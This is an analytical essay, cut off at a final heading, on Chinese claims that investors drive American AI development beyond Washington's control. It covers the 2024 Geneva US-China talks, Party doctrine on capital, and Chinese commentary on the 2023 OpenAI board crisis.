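# Chinese views of American AI development as driven by capital and beyond state control

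## What is the claim, and who in China makes it?

American companies train many of the world's most capable AI models, largely with investors' money. Some Chinese scholars, commentators and former officials conclude from this that profit-seeking firms and their backers set the pace of American AI, and that the US government cannot or will not restrain them. In Chinese political writing, "capital" (资本) means investors and profit-seeking firms as a single force that has its own interests and that the state should direct.

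The view matters for diplomacy because any agreement between the United States and China on the risks of AI would rest on restraint pledges, meaning promises by a government or a company to slow, limit or submit to checks on AI development. The companies whose conduct matters most are the frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others), which train the most capable models. A Chinese negotiator who thinks Washington does not control these labs has little reason to concede much in return for Washington's pledge.

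### The Geneva talks

Patrick Zhang stated the doubt most clearly in his English-language newsletter, Geopolitechs, when he wrote about the first US-China government talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed at Woodside, California, that their experts should meet. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American one. Zhang called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", in which the two sides agreed only that AI brings opportunities and risks and needs global governance. He noticed that Beijing had sent Yang's department rather than the arms-control department, which normally negotiates on AI governance, and took this to mean that Beijing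 saw the talks mainly as part of its relations with America.

Zhang then described what he had heard at expert meetings over the preceding months. The Americans wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Most of the Chinese experts cared more about their country's right to develop AI and about American export controls. Some of them also thought China was already ahead in regulation, since Chinese companies had long had legal duties on watermarking, training data and safety evaluation. In the US, they saw no law from Congress to regulate AI, a White House executive order whose future was in doubt because of the coming election, and voluntary commitments that companies had made to the government but that no law enforced. In these circumstances, Zhang wrote, both the Chinese government and Chinese companies had "little confidence in the US's regulatory intent and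 capability".

Zhang did not distinguish complaints about intent from complaints about capability, and he did not mention capital. His argument is about legal instruments and how long they last.

Zhang writes in *About Geotechnopolitics* that he spent eleven years at the Foreign Ministry and led China's international negotiations on rules for cyberspace until 2021. He has since worked as an analyst at a global technology company, and he presents the newsletter as his personal view. He had been out of the ministry for about three years when the delegations met. His sentence reports an impression from conversations, with no survey or named official to support it. It is good evidence that a well-connected former diplomat heard this doubt often enough to treat it as general, but weaker evidence of what "the Chinese government" believed, because the people whose views he describes are experts.

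Neither government's own account of Geneva contains the doubt. In the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), the American side called the discussion "candid and constructive" and complained of the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In its readout, which Geopolitechs reproduced in both languages, the Chinese Foreign Ministry backed a leading role for the United Nations and protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. Analysts at a Singapore school of international studies, RSIS (2024), picked out that protest as a key point. The protest concerns Washington's power over Chinese companies, and the ministry added nothing about its power over American ones. The readout therefore can't be cited in support of Zhang, though it doesn't refute him either, since diplomats do leave things out of readouts.

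### What could bind an American lab

Four kinds of instrument could impose new limits on a frontier lab, and they differ mostly in who can take them away again.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Both houses pass it and the president signs it, or two-thirds of each house override a veto | A later Congress; the courts, if it breaches the Constitution |
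| Executive order | The president alone, using powers that the Constitution or Congress already gives | Any later president, without Congress; the courts; Congress, by passing a law |
| State law | A state legislature, normally with the governor's signature | The same state's legislature; the courts; Congress, through preemption |
| Voluntary commitment | A company | The company |

An act of Congress is the hardest form of AI regulation to pass or repeal. Tech Policy Press' *The AI deregulation agenda has helped create an AI bubble* supports Zhang's first reason by noting that the United States lacked significant AI regulation before Donald Trump's second term, with Biden's 2023 order as the main exception. Two years after Geneva, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) were still asking Congress for an AI law in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*.

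The obstacles are partly constitutional, and Chinese analysts know them well. Shen Yi, a professor of international politics at Fudan University, discussed them in a talk after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The Shanghai commentary site Guancha (观察者网) published the talk as *两天蒸发2.5万亿美元，美国AI资本会不会转向中国？* (2026) ("Will American AI capital turn to China?"). He pointed out that the Democrats had no agreed plan for AI, and that companies with money at stake could lobby Trump to veto whatever they passed.

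A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, but a later president can revoke it the same way. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A voluntary commitment is weaker still, because no regulator can order a company to keep a promise just because it made one. A company that drops a commitment may damage its reputation, and may get into legal trouble if it has misled its customers.

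Zhang does not list state law. A state can regulate companies that do business within its borders, and California is an obvious place to do it because several of the labs have their headquarters there. The threat to such laws is federal preemption. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a whole field. A president cannot preempt state law by order alone, but he can withhold some federal money from the states, tell his lawyers to sue them, or ask agencies to use whatever preemptive powers Congress has given them.

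Chinese accounts sometimes overstate what Trump's December 2025 order on AI did. Li Ruixiang's essay *美国科技巨头深度侵蚀公共权力的表现与影响* (2026) ("How American tech giants deeply erode public power"), carried by the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), says the order established a "single rule" for AI and limited the states' core regulatory powers. But the order left the states free to enforce their generally applicable laws, as a Shanghai government website noted in *卡托研究所解析特朗普政府的 AI 政策框架*, its digest of an American think tank's analysis. MacCleery (2026) reported in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* that the White House was still urging Congress to preempt state AI laws in March 2026. This suggests that the order had not settled the matter.

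### Whose words count as evidence of what

Chinese writing about American AI comes from very different desks, and the same sentence means different things depending on who wrote it.

In September 2026, reporters asked the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about American executives' calls to slow AI development. He replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). His reply is official policy, but it doesn't address capital or the US government's control over American companies. Officials give longer statements of position in speeches, such as the one on international rules for AI by Ma Xinmin, the ministry's legal adviser, in Geopolitechs' *Legal adviser of China's foreign ministry*.

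*People's Daily* is the organ of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and its own commentaries are a fair guide to the line the leadership wants followed. On 1 September 2026 its website, People's Daily Online, reposted a commentary from the tabloid Global Times, *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), and credited it to the tabloid. Quoting that text as "People's Daily" overstates its authority.

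State media also write for two audiences. Their English-language output is evidence of what the authorities are content for foreigners to hear. Sometimes it just restates the official account. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), for example, closely follows the ministry's readout, and the government posted it on its own English site. Chinese-language reports are a better guide to what readers at home learn about America. Two days after Guo's remarks, the Xinhua reporter Tan Jingjing (谭晶晶) (2026) gave a sober summary of the American argument in *综述丨AI发展须降速？* ("Must AI development slow down?"). Tan included Trump's assertion that the US government holds strong criminal and regulatory powers over AI companies. Trump was boasting, but someone who had read only this article would not conclude that the companies were beyond state control.

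Global Times needs more careful reading than the other sources because foreign journalists quote it so often. The newspaper, part of the People's Daily group, relays official remarks, as in *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, a short report of what Guo had said. It also adds to them. Its article on the Geneva talks, *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), quotes experts who blamed "US hegemony", a phrase missing from the ministry's readout. The newspaper publishes its own polemics too. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* sets Guo's mild answer beside a Global Times editorial that accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of trying to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

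Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI*, a commentary that People's Daily Online reposted, criticizes American politicians for "shackling their own tech firms" and using government contracts as a weapon to dictate corporate decisions. This describes companies under Washington's control, which is close to the opposite of the view that capital has escaped the state. A researcher could therefore quote Global Times on either side. A quotation shows which argument the editors found useful that day, but calling that argument Chinese policy would require finding it in a ministry statement or government document.

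State think tanks and university centres are harder to classify. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings several institutions together, gives a platform to people such as Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers found that its leaders have credibly claimed government support, though the exact relationship is unclear. When such people speak, an outsider often cannot tell whether they are advising the government or explaining its position. The views of university scholars further from office, such as Shen, show which ideas are circulating among people whom officials may read. So do those of Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, who wrote in China-US Focus in September 2025 that Trump's AI plan showed his administration's alignment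 with the "tech right" and its "pro-capital innovation culture".

Expert opinion does sometimes become policy. Carnegie Endowment (2024) researchers traced Chinese worries about catastrophic AI risk from a scientist's paper and lectures to an AI ethics document that the Science Ministry's expert committee issued in September 2021. They treated that document, not the lectures, as the first hint that the concern had entered policy discussion. The claim about American capital appears in neither the Geneva readout nor Guo's remarks, so neither source shows that it has entered policy discussion.

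The business press has commercial reasons to publish. Li's essay, which Huxiu republished from the social media account of *Wenhua Zongheng*, a journal of ideas, makes the claim fully and forcefully, with figures for lobbying and campaign donations. Its appearance on a business site shows that the argument has an audience beyond party media, but not that officials share it. Li's byline gives no affiliation.

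In independent English-language newsletters such as Zhang's, people who know the system from inside interpret it, mainly for foreign readers. Zichen Wang, who founded another of these newsletters, Pekingnology, says he worked at Xinhua for more than eleven years before joining a Beijing think tank. Social media is more a channel than a kind of speaker, since the Foreign Ministry's department published its Geneva readout on WeChat, which also carried Li's essay. An anonymous post there shows little more than that an opinion circulates and that the censors have let it stand.

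Public and private opinion can also differ. The Hindustan Times column *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reported in late 2026 that Chinese officials say publicly that they have no interest in American chips, while analysts admit privately that Chinese AI companies would suffer greatly without them. The column names none of these analysts, so it is a starting point for further research rather than documented evidence of their views.

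### Capital in the driving seat, and the state's hand on the brake

The claim has two parts. The first is that capital drives American AI development, so that investors' money and the hope of profit decide what the labs build and how fast. The second is that the state cannot control that development. Each part needs separate proof, because a state can control an industry that investors own. American airlines, for example, are owned by investors, and regulators still ground their aircraft.

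Chinese observers also provide evidence against the second proposition, that American AI is beyond state control. According to the Hindustan Times column, Chinese policy circles are delighted that Trump could pressure Nvidia, the chipmaker, into reinstating Jensen Huang as chief executive. Shen said American AI depends on high valuations and outside finance, and then described how badly an election had shaken the industry. The Nasdaq fell by about 5.5 per cent on 5 November 2026, while the Democrats' plans were still only proposals. The investors in his account are powerful, but they fear Congress and need a president who can veto its bills.

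An American writer shares this suspicion in Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms*, which says that lawmakers have protected the technology industry and that in 2026 they refused to regulate or tax it because they feared losing ground to China. This claim is about politicians' willingness to act and doesn't address their legal power.

"Beyond state control" can mean at least three things. The weak-government reading is that Washington wants to restrain the labs but lacks the power. The captured-government reading is that Washington has the power, but the companies shape what it wants. The joint-strategy reading is that Washington and the companies pursue American dominance together, and talk of restraint serves that aim. Zhang's "intent and capability" is compatible with all three. Li mostly argues for capture, through donations, lobbying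 and executives who move into government, but he also describes a "symbiosis" (政商共生) in which the state protects the companies abroad and they help it maintain digital hegemony. An act of Congress would largely answer someone who holds the weak-government reading, but it would do much less to persuade someone who holds the joint-strategy reading, because they would question the act's purpose.

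## Why do Chinese analysts see capital as the driver of American AI?

Chinese analysts who describe American AI as driven by capital are borrowing ideas that the Communist Party developed for Chinese companies. Party leaders settled most of the vocabulary between December 2020 and April 2022, when they were mainly worried about Chinese internet platforms. Their main texts on the subject don't discuss American AI, so the analysts had to apply the ideas to it themselves.

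### "Disorderly expansion" and "traffic lights"

On 11 December 2020 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, promised to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital" (资本无序扩张) in the coming year, according to CGTN's *China vows to strengthen anti-monopoly efforts in 2021* (2020). A week later the leadership repeated the promise at the Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting that sets the tone for economic policy. The sixth of eight tasks for 2021 in the conference's official readout combines the new slogan with tougher anti-monopoly enforcement, and includes a promise to help platform companies innovate and compete abroad.

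The first task on the list is more directly relevant to AI. Under it, the state organizes major scientific and technological innovation and chooses its direction, while companies do much of the innovating. Xinhua's *China holds key economic meeting to plan for 2021* (2020) reported both points in English.

In an article that Lu Min (陆敏) and Zhou Lin (周琳) wrote after the conference, Zhu Ning, a finance scholar at Tsinghua University, said people worried that capital's pursuit of quick profit might stifle other innovation. They also worried, he said, that capital might seek monopolies that harm consumers and use its influence over the media to change how the public feels about monopoly. An economist at the Bank of Communications complained in the same article that big internet companies were competing for user traffic when they should have been funding basic science.

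Chinese regulators were already acting against technology companies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how they suspended the financial technology company Ant Group's share offering at the last minute, then fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. In some cases, state entities took seats on company boards.

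Xi Jinping called for "traffic lights" (红绿灯) for capital in a speech on 8 December 2021. China Daily's *'Traffic lights' for better use of capital* (2021) explained the phrase to foreign readers that month, but the Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, did not publish the speech until May 2022. In *The Correct Understanding of Major Theoretical and Practical Problems of China's Development*, Xi (2022) said that capital differs in many ways between socialist and capitalist societies but chases profit in both. He wanted rules that applied to every type of capital, as traffic lights apply to every vehicle. He blamed the disorder in China on poor understanding and a lack of supervision, and said the aim was to make capital orderly, not to eliminate it.

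*People's Daily* also discussed "traffic lights" for capital in February 2022. According to Caixin's *Businesses Should Abide by 'Traffic Lights' in Capital Expansion, People's Daily Says* (2022), the lights were meant to make businesses "obey the leadership of the party". In the editorial that Caixin translated as *People's Daily Editorial on Setting Up 'Traffic Lights' for Capital Expansion* (2022), the newspaper also reassured investors that preventing unchecked growth did not mean doing away with capital.

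The Politburo devoted a study session to capital on 29 April 2022. Xinhua's *Xi stresses healthy development of capital in China* (2022) is the fullest official statement in English of the Party's doctrine on capital. Xi called capital "an important driver" of productivity, but said that without regulation and constraint its profit-seeking would do "inestimable damage" to the country's development. He called guiding capital an important part of the Party's leadership over economic work and asked Marxist economists to study the question further.

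### Profit without limit, and a state above it

Qiu Haiping of Renmin University published one such study in Chinese three months later, and it appeared in English as *Several theoretical issues on the socialist utilization of capital* (2023). He starts from a formula of Karl Marx's. A farmer who sells grain and buys a coat with the money goes from commodity to money to commodity, or C–M–C, and can stop once he has the coat. An investor starts with money, buys commodities (including people's labour) and sells the product for more money:

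M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM

The investor's aim is the increase, ΔM. Because he starts with money and ends with more money, he can reinvest M′ as the next M, and the process has no built-in end. This is what Marxists mean when they say that capital seeks profit without limit. Qiu thinks this is also true under socialism.

He nevertheless wants China to use capital. China rejected it almost completely after 1956, and he blames the planned economy of those years for waste, low efficiency and slow improvement in living standards. China was also poor and needed foreign investment and the technology that came with it. In his view, capital organizes production well in any market economy, but whether anyone can contain the harm capital does depends on the political system.

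According to the doctrine, the Party stands above capital in China and can direct it. In Marx's account, as Qiu summarizes it, private ownership of the means of production divides society into classes, and the class that dominates the economy also holds political power. A reader who accepts both statements will doubt that the American government can referee American companies. Qiu himself doesn't draw this conclusion about AI.

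Even if capitalists as a class hold power in Washington, they don't all want the same thing. Qiu quotes Marx's remark that capitalists unite against workers while there is "little love lost between them in competition among themselves". A chipmaker, a frontier lab and a bank may want three different AI laws, and a government can side with one against another. The theory is therefore weak evidence about whether Washington could stop a particular lab from training a particular model.

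The official texts also acknowledge that capital can capture officials in China. In his 2021 speech, Xi listed collusion between officials and businesspeople among the causes of China's financial risks, and in April 2022 he called for strict handling of the corruption behind platform monopolies. The doctrine claims that in China the Party can root out such problems.

### The American case

American examples were part of the argument almost from the start. In *Preventing the disorderly expansion of capital*, from January 2021, the state broadcaster's presenter Michael Wang (2021) told an English-speaking audience that capital was neither good nor bad, and cited the origins of the 2008 financial crisis and the technology bubble of the early 2000s as warnings. In his 2021 speech, Xi gave a related warning that some Western economies had drifted from the "real" to the "virtual" (脱实向虚), meaning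 from productive industry towards finance.

Qiao Xiao (乔骁), a financial commentator, called the American AI boom a "carnival of capital" (资本的狂欢) in a Chinese-language op-ed for Global Times in March 2026. He wrote that five companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) would spend nearly $700 billion on data centres in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 and $245 billion in 2024. He also described a loop in which large technology companies invest in AI labs and the labs spend the money on their investors' chips and cloud services. This reminded him of the last days of the dot-com bubble, when suppliers lent customers the money to buy their products. He said the United States had no unified, mandatory federal system for regulating AI, and compared it to a sports car without brakes.

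Luo Zhiheng, chief economist at the brokerage Yuekai Securities, compares American and Chinese AI in *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026), a commentary in the business magazine Caixin. The wording below comes from an AI-generated summary that Caixin publishes with the piece, and may not be Luo's. According to the summary, the differences between the two countries come from finance and organization. Private investors drive American AI with a zero-sum mindset "focused on revenue and valuation", while China writes AI into state economic plans and funds it with government and industrial capital. American labs pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could match people across most kinds of work, while Chinese labs concentrate on practical industrial problems. Luo warns that American investors may be inflating a bubble and that Chinese planners may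 be building computing centres that nobody needs.

Caixin's *America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025) draws a similar contrast between a market-led system and a top-down one, though its summary, also AI-generated, doesn't mention revenue or valuation. The summary describes the Genesis Mission, a Trump administration programme of late 2025 that directed the Department of Energy to combine federal data and supercomputers with private AI, as a pivot towards the national mobilization that America had long criticized in others. It also lists fragmented regulation among the obstacles to American AI. By this account, the state is involved in American AI, both by launching such programmes and by getting in companies' way.

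Both summaries support the idea that private money sets the direction of American AI, but neither contains the claim that Washington can't restrain the companies. Of these three pieces, only Qiao's comes close to making that claim.

### Private firms in China

Private companies do most of the AI development in China too, which complicates the contrast between American capital and Chinese planning. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent invested heavily in AI. Singer and Sheehan report that China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, ahead of the American 38 per cent. Some of this was state money, since local and central authorities had been setting up an average of 238 government venture funds a year, but private investors in China and abroad also put in a great deal.

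Chinese companies also lobby. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published draft rules that required generative AI developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Scholars held roundtables and published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and in July the regulator issued a softer version. Singer and Sheehan attribute the change partly to a weak economy and the shock of ChatGPT, which had shown Chinese leaders that their companies were behind.

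A defender of the Chinese model could reply that the Party chose to relent and could tighten the rules again, which the crackdown on Ant and Alibaba makes believable. But an analyst who sees Baidu's success in softening a rule as evidence of a wise state guiding capital can't treat an American lab's similar success as proof, by itself, that capital has escaped the state.

Chinese AI doesn't look especially orderly to people who work on it, either. Daniel Fu collects their complaints in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (2025). Zhu Songchun (朱松纯), who directs a state-backed programme on general AI, called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that companies wasted enormous resources by building one foundation model after another. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that if every province duplicated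 the same projects, it would lead to overcapacity and bad debts. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

Much of this waste comes from local officials, who use public money to compete for prestige projects. If officials under Party leadership can produce a rush of duplicate investment, overbuilding in America is poor evidence that the American government lacks control.

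### Three readings and what each leads us to expect

Chinese authors give different reasons for American inaction, and few of them fit neatly into one of the three readings.

Qiao comes closest to arguing that the American government is too weak to control AI, since he describes a missing federal system and a lack of brakes. He doesn't quite hold that view, because he presents regulation as a matter of institutions, incentives and political courage, and a government that lacks courage may still have enough power to regulate. He also points out that civil aviation and the drug industry got their strict rules after disasters, which suggests he thinks AI can still be regulated.

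Li Ruixiang, the essayist on tech giants and public power, more clearly represents the view that the American government has been captured. In related academic work, Cai Cuihong (蔡翠红) and Wang Yibo (王奕博), writing in 2026 about Trump's AI strategy, cite Chinese research on how the "technology right" (技术右翼) influences his policy. Such influence does not amount to capture, since a president may listen to people he already agrees with.

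Two scholars express part of the joint-strategy reading. Xiao Qian wrote in *Behind America's New AI Policy* (2025) that the Biden and Trump administrations both aimed to keep America's technological lead and win the global competition. Gao Qiqi (高奇琦), a political scientist at the East China University of Political Science and Law, argues in Marxist terms that American elites hold a "fantasy" of keeping the productive power of AI for themselves (独占幻想). Neither passage includes the other half of the reading, that talk of restraint serves the same aim. The Global Times editorial about Dario Amodei and "regulatory monopolies" came closer to making that claim.

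The readings matter because they lead to different expectations. Suppose Congress passed a law on frontier AI.

| Reading | What its holder should expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-government | Companies defy the law or stall it in court, and agencies can't make them obey | A lab changes its conduct at real cost because an agency ordered it to |
| Captured-government | Congress writes the law to suit the companies | Congress passes a costly rule that the leading companies fought |
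| Joint-strategy | The law restrains foreign rivals and spares American labs | Washington enforces limits that slow American labs even where rivals gain |

A mild law would prove little, since it would be expected under either capture or a joint strategy. The export controls of October 2022 are a better test. Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips, which threatened the sales of Nvidia, the main American supplier, and Nvidia responded by designing new chips that complied with the controls. A government that did what its companies wanted would probably have left those sales alone, so the episode counts somewhat against capture. It fits the joint-strategy reading best, because the restraint was aimed at a rival. But the controls limited an American company's sales to China without restricting what American labs could build.

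## What did Chinese observers conclude from the 2023 OpenAI board crisis?

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned five days later. The board belonged to a nonprofit meant to put humanity's interests ahead of profit, so many people took his return as proof that profit had taken priority. Some Chinese commentators agreed, but very little of the Chinese commentary discussed the American government.

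### A board that investors could not vote out

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that hoped to raise $1 billion in donations. After three years it had about $130 million, far too little for the computers and researchers it needed, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money.

Cai Shumin (蔡淑敏), Ma Yunfei (马云飞) and Qin Mingwei (秦铭蔚) (2023), in *OpenAI动荡背后的理想与现实* ("Ideals and reality behind the turmoil at OpenAI"), explained OpenAI's structure to readers of a Chinese financial newspaper. The nonprofit wholly owned a managing company, which controlled a subsidiary. Investors and employees had a claim on the subsidiary's profits up to a cap, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* puts Microsoft's cap at 100 times its initial investment.

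The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission. They could dismiss the chief executive, and they decided when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted that they could also halt the attempt to build it. Investors had no vote on these decisions and were warned in writing that they might lose their entire investment.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. Press reports often said that it owned 49 per cent of the company, but ViniWang, writing for a Chinese technology outlet, pointed out that this stake was in the subsidiary and gave Microsoft no say over the nonprofit. Coinlive's *The whole story of OpenAI's coup*, another Chinese account, described Microsoft as a business partner with a right to profits but no equity. In December 2023, Microsoft itself denied being a shareholder. Britain's antitrust watchdog was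 examining the relationship at the time, Fortune reported.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who told Altman on a video call, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In their announcement, quoted in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no details. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of Altman's removal minutes before the public did.

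Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and the board chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, to run the company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. According to Global Times, more than 730 OpenAI staff signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down and Altman came back. DW (2023), Germany's international broadcaster, gave a lower figure, reporting that nearly all of almost 700 employees had made the threat. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

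On 22 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo was the only old director who stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft later got a non-voting observer seat.

### Palace intrigue, and some analysis

Much of the Chinese coverage treated the crisis as entertainment. Writers called it a "palace intrigue" (宫斗), after a popular kind of costume drama. Shixin (世昕) of the media outlet Ciwei Gongshe (刺猬公社) described executioners lying in wait behind Sutskever's text message in an account of the first 72 hours. Global Times' *Chinese netizens let their imaginations run wild as Sam Altman returns to* (2023) collected jokes from the social media site Weibo. Some users said that even Netflix couldn't have written it, and one imagined a time traveller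 arranging the dismissal to give humanity more time to resist AI. The jokes show that people in China were following the story closely, but they contain no theory about capital.

The same Global Times article contains the bluntest version of the claim that capital defeated safety. It reported that "some" saw Altman's return as a victory for commercialization over a few humans who had tried to slow AI down but "were powerless in the face of capitalists". The article did not name these people or say whether they were Chinese.

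The two scholars it did name were more measured. Li Zonghui, who studies AI law at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, thought the two camps at OpenAI were not so far apart, since even safety-minded research needs a lot of money. He said the balance between profit and safety was still undecided. He also observed that capital investment leads AI research in China and that a non-governmental organization could not do such work there, so he is an awkward source for a contrast between American capital and Chinese planning. Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University said China had avoided a similar dispute because its government had moved quickly to regulate while its companies pressed ahead. This implies that Washington had been slower, but not that it was unable to act.

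A Global Times reporter argued the next day in *World's focus on crisis at OpenAI shows necessity of stronger global governance* (2023) that the course of AI should be a matter for all parties, not for "capitalists in Silicon Valley and Wall Street", because capital has "inherent profit-seeking and risk-taking tendencies". That phrase is close to the Party's own language about capital. The reporter used this argument to promote the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched a month earlier, and a larger role for the United Nations, and ended by urging Chinese companies to speed up. The commentary didn't discuss whether Washington could control OpenAI. Neither did the passage in Ip (2023), *'OpenAI Odyssey' a tale of power and principles*, a China Daily opinion piece, that traces OpenAI's drift towards commerce to the departure of Elon Musk, one of its founders.

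Those articles were in English, for foreign readers. Chinese-language writers paid more attention to how OpenAI worked. 01.me's *The Story of Sam Altman and OpenAI* (2023), first published on the question-and-answer site Zhihu two days after the dismissal, repeats a rumour that the quarrel was about computing power. Altman's side reportedly wanted more chips to serve paying users of ChatGPT, while Sutskever's wanted them for new models and safety research. The post is hearsay, but it describes how commercial success could leave less computing power for safety work without anyone deciding to abandon that work. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, which was to work out how to keep very capable AI under human control. According to later press reports, the team never received that share.

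Cai and colleagues came closest to a reasoned version of the claim. They wrote that the "commercially radical" side seemed to have gained the upper hand over the "scientifically conservative" one. They also reported a common view that Microsoft might be the biggest winner, which they credited to Nadella's skill in keeping every option open. They expected the argument over safety to continue, and noted that Altman had largely designed the structure that let the board dismiss him. Wallstreetcn's *The OpenAI farce comes to an end, is Meta the "biggest winner"* (2023) focused more on the contest between technology giants, and relayed analysts' suggestion that Meta had quietly gained the most.

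One Chinese scholar argued that large, rich companies are more cautious than start-ups. Ding Yazhi (丁雅栀) and Chen Zishuai (陈子帅), reporting for the Chinese-language edition of Global Times just before Altman's return, interviewed Liang Huaixin (梁怀新) of the University of International Business and Economics. He said that Microsoft and Amazon try to avoid conflict with regulators because they have huge existing businesses, while start-ups tend to neglect risk because they need to move fast to break into the market. The reporters also listed a pledge by Microsoft and six other companies to test the safety of generative AI tools before release, and treated it as a sign of caution. They raised none of the doubts about voluntary commitments that Zhang heard from Chinese experts the following year.

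Beyond these brief interviews, Chinese scholarship on the crisis is hard to find, though more may well exist, because searches from outside China turn up English pages far more readily than Chinese journals. In the available record, a few journalists and some unnamed observers said something like capital rules American AI. That is not enough evidence to say that "Chinese analysts concluded" this from the crisis.

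### Americans said it first, or at least louder

American writers reached the same conclusion within days. On 21 November, before Altman's return was settled, Aspan (2023) wrote in Fortune that the richer side tends to prevail in conflicts between nonprofits and for-profits (*The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash, the one…*). Malaysia's The Star republished a New York Times column under the title *AI belongs to the capitalists now* (2023). *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, called the nonprofit "entirely beholden" to capitalism.

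Katharina Pistor, a professor of comparative law at Columbia University, made the fullest argument in her Project Syndicate article *In AI, Capital Wins Again*. Microsoft had no formal control over OpenAI, she wrote, but its offer to hire Altman and anyone who would follow him endangered OpenAI's finances, and the structure collapsed. She expected Microsoft to make the decisions from then on. She compared OpenAI with other cases in which, as she saw it, profit had prevailed over a promise. In one, Larry Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock, had predicted a great shift towards sustainable investment and later played it down.

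Her last example, banking, is the only one that concerns the state. Governments let private banks create most of the money in circulation and rescue those banks in a crisis. Few governments dare to take back control because they fear that capital will leave the country. She writes that "sovereigns dance to capital's tune" and that a small nonprofit had no chance of resisting capital if states can't.

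Pistor's argument goes further than any of the Chinese articles on the crisis. It would suit a Chinese writer who wanted to argue that Washington can't restrain the labs, but no Chinese writer is known to have cited Pistor. There is also no sign that Chinese writers borrowed from the other American critics, although Ding and Chen openly took their division of the industry into two camps from The Economist. A Chinese journalist could easily have reached the idea without Pistor, since the Party had been warning about profit-seeking capital for years.

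### What the crisis is evidence of

The crisis is good evidence that a company's internal controls can fail even when they are legally sound. The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, and investors had no say, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*. But Microsoft had long-term access to OpenAI's technology and enough money to hire its staff. If the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no employees.

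It is harder to say that capital did this, because the staff applied much of the pressure. Many were presumably loyal to Altman, but they could also gain financially from the company's growth, since OpenAI's profit-sharing arrangement covered employees as well as outside investors. Their signatures on the staff letter don't show how much each motive counted.

The claim that capital defeated *safety* is even harder to support. The directors complained about Altman's lack of candour and did not mention safety, and even the Scientific American writer conceded that no outsider knew why he was dismissed. Later reports described complaints by senior staff about how Altman treated people, and a quarrel over his attempt to remove Toner from the board. Worries about safety and the pace of commercialization seem to have contributed too. Investors and staff together reversed a decision by a board that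 existed to protect OpenAI's mission, but nobody knows whether that decision would have made AI safer.

No government tried to intervene in the crisis. No agency ordered OpenAI to keep its directors or told Microsoft to withdraw its offer, so nobody found out whether such an order would have worked. Washington had no AI law to invoke, which could be read as a sign of weakness, but a government with strong powers over AI might also have stayed out of a fight over who should be chief executive. Better evidence of a weak government would be a case in which it tried to restrain a lab and failed.

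### The attorneys general

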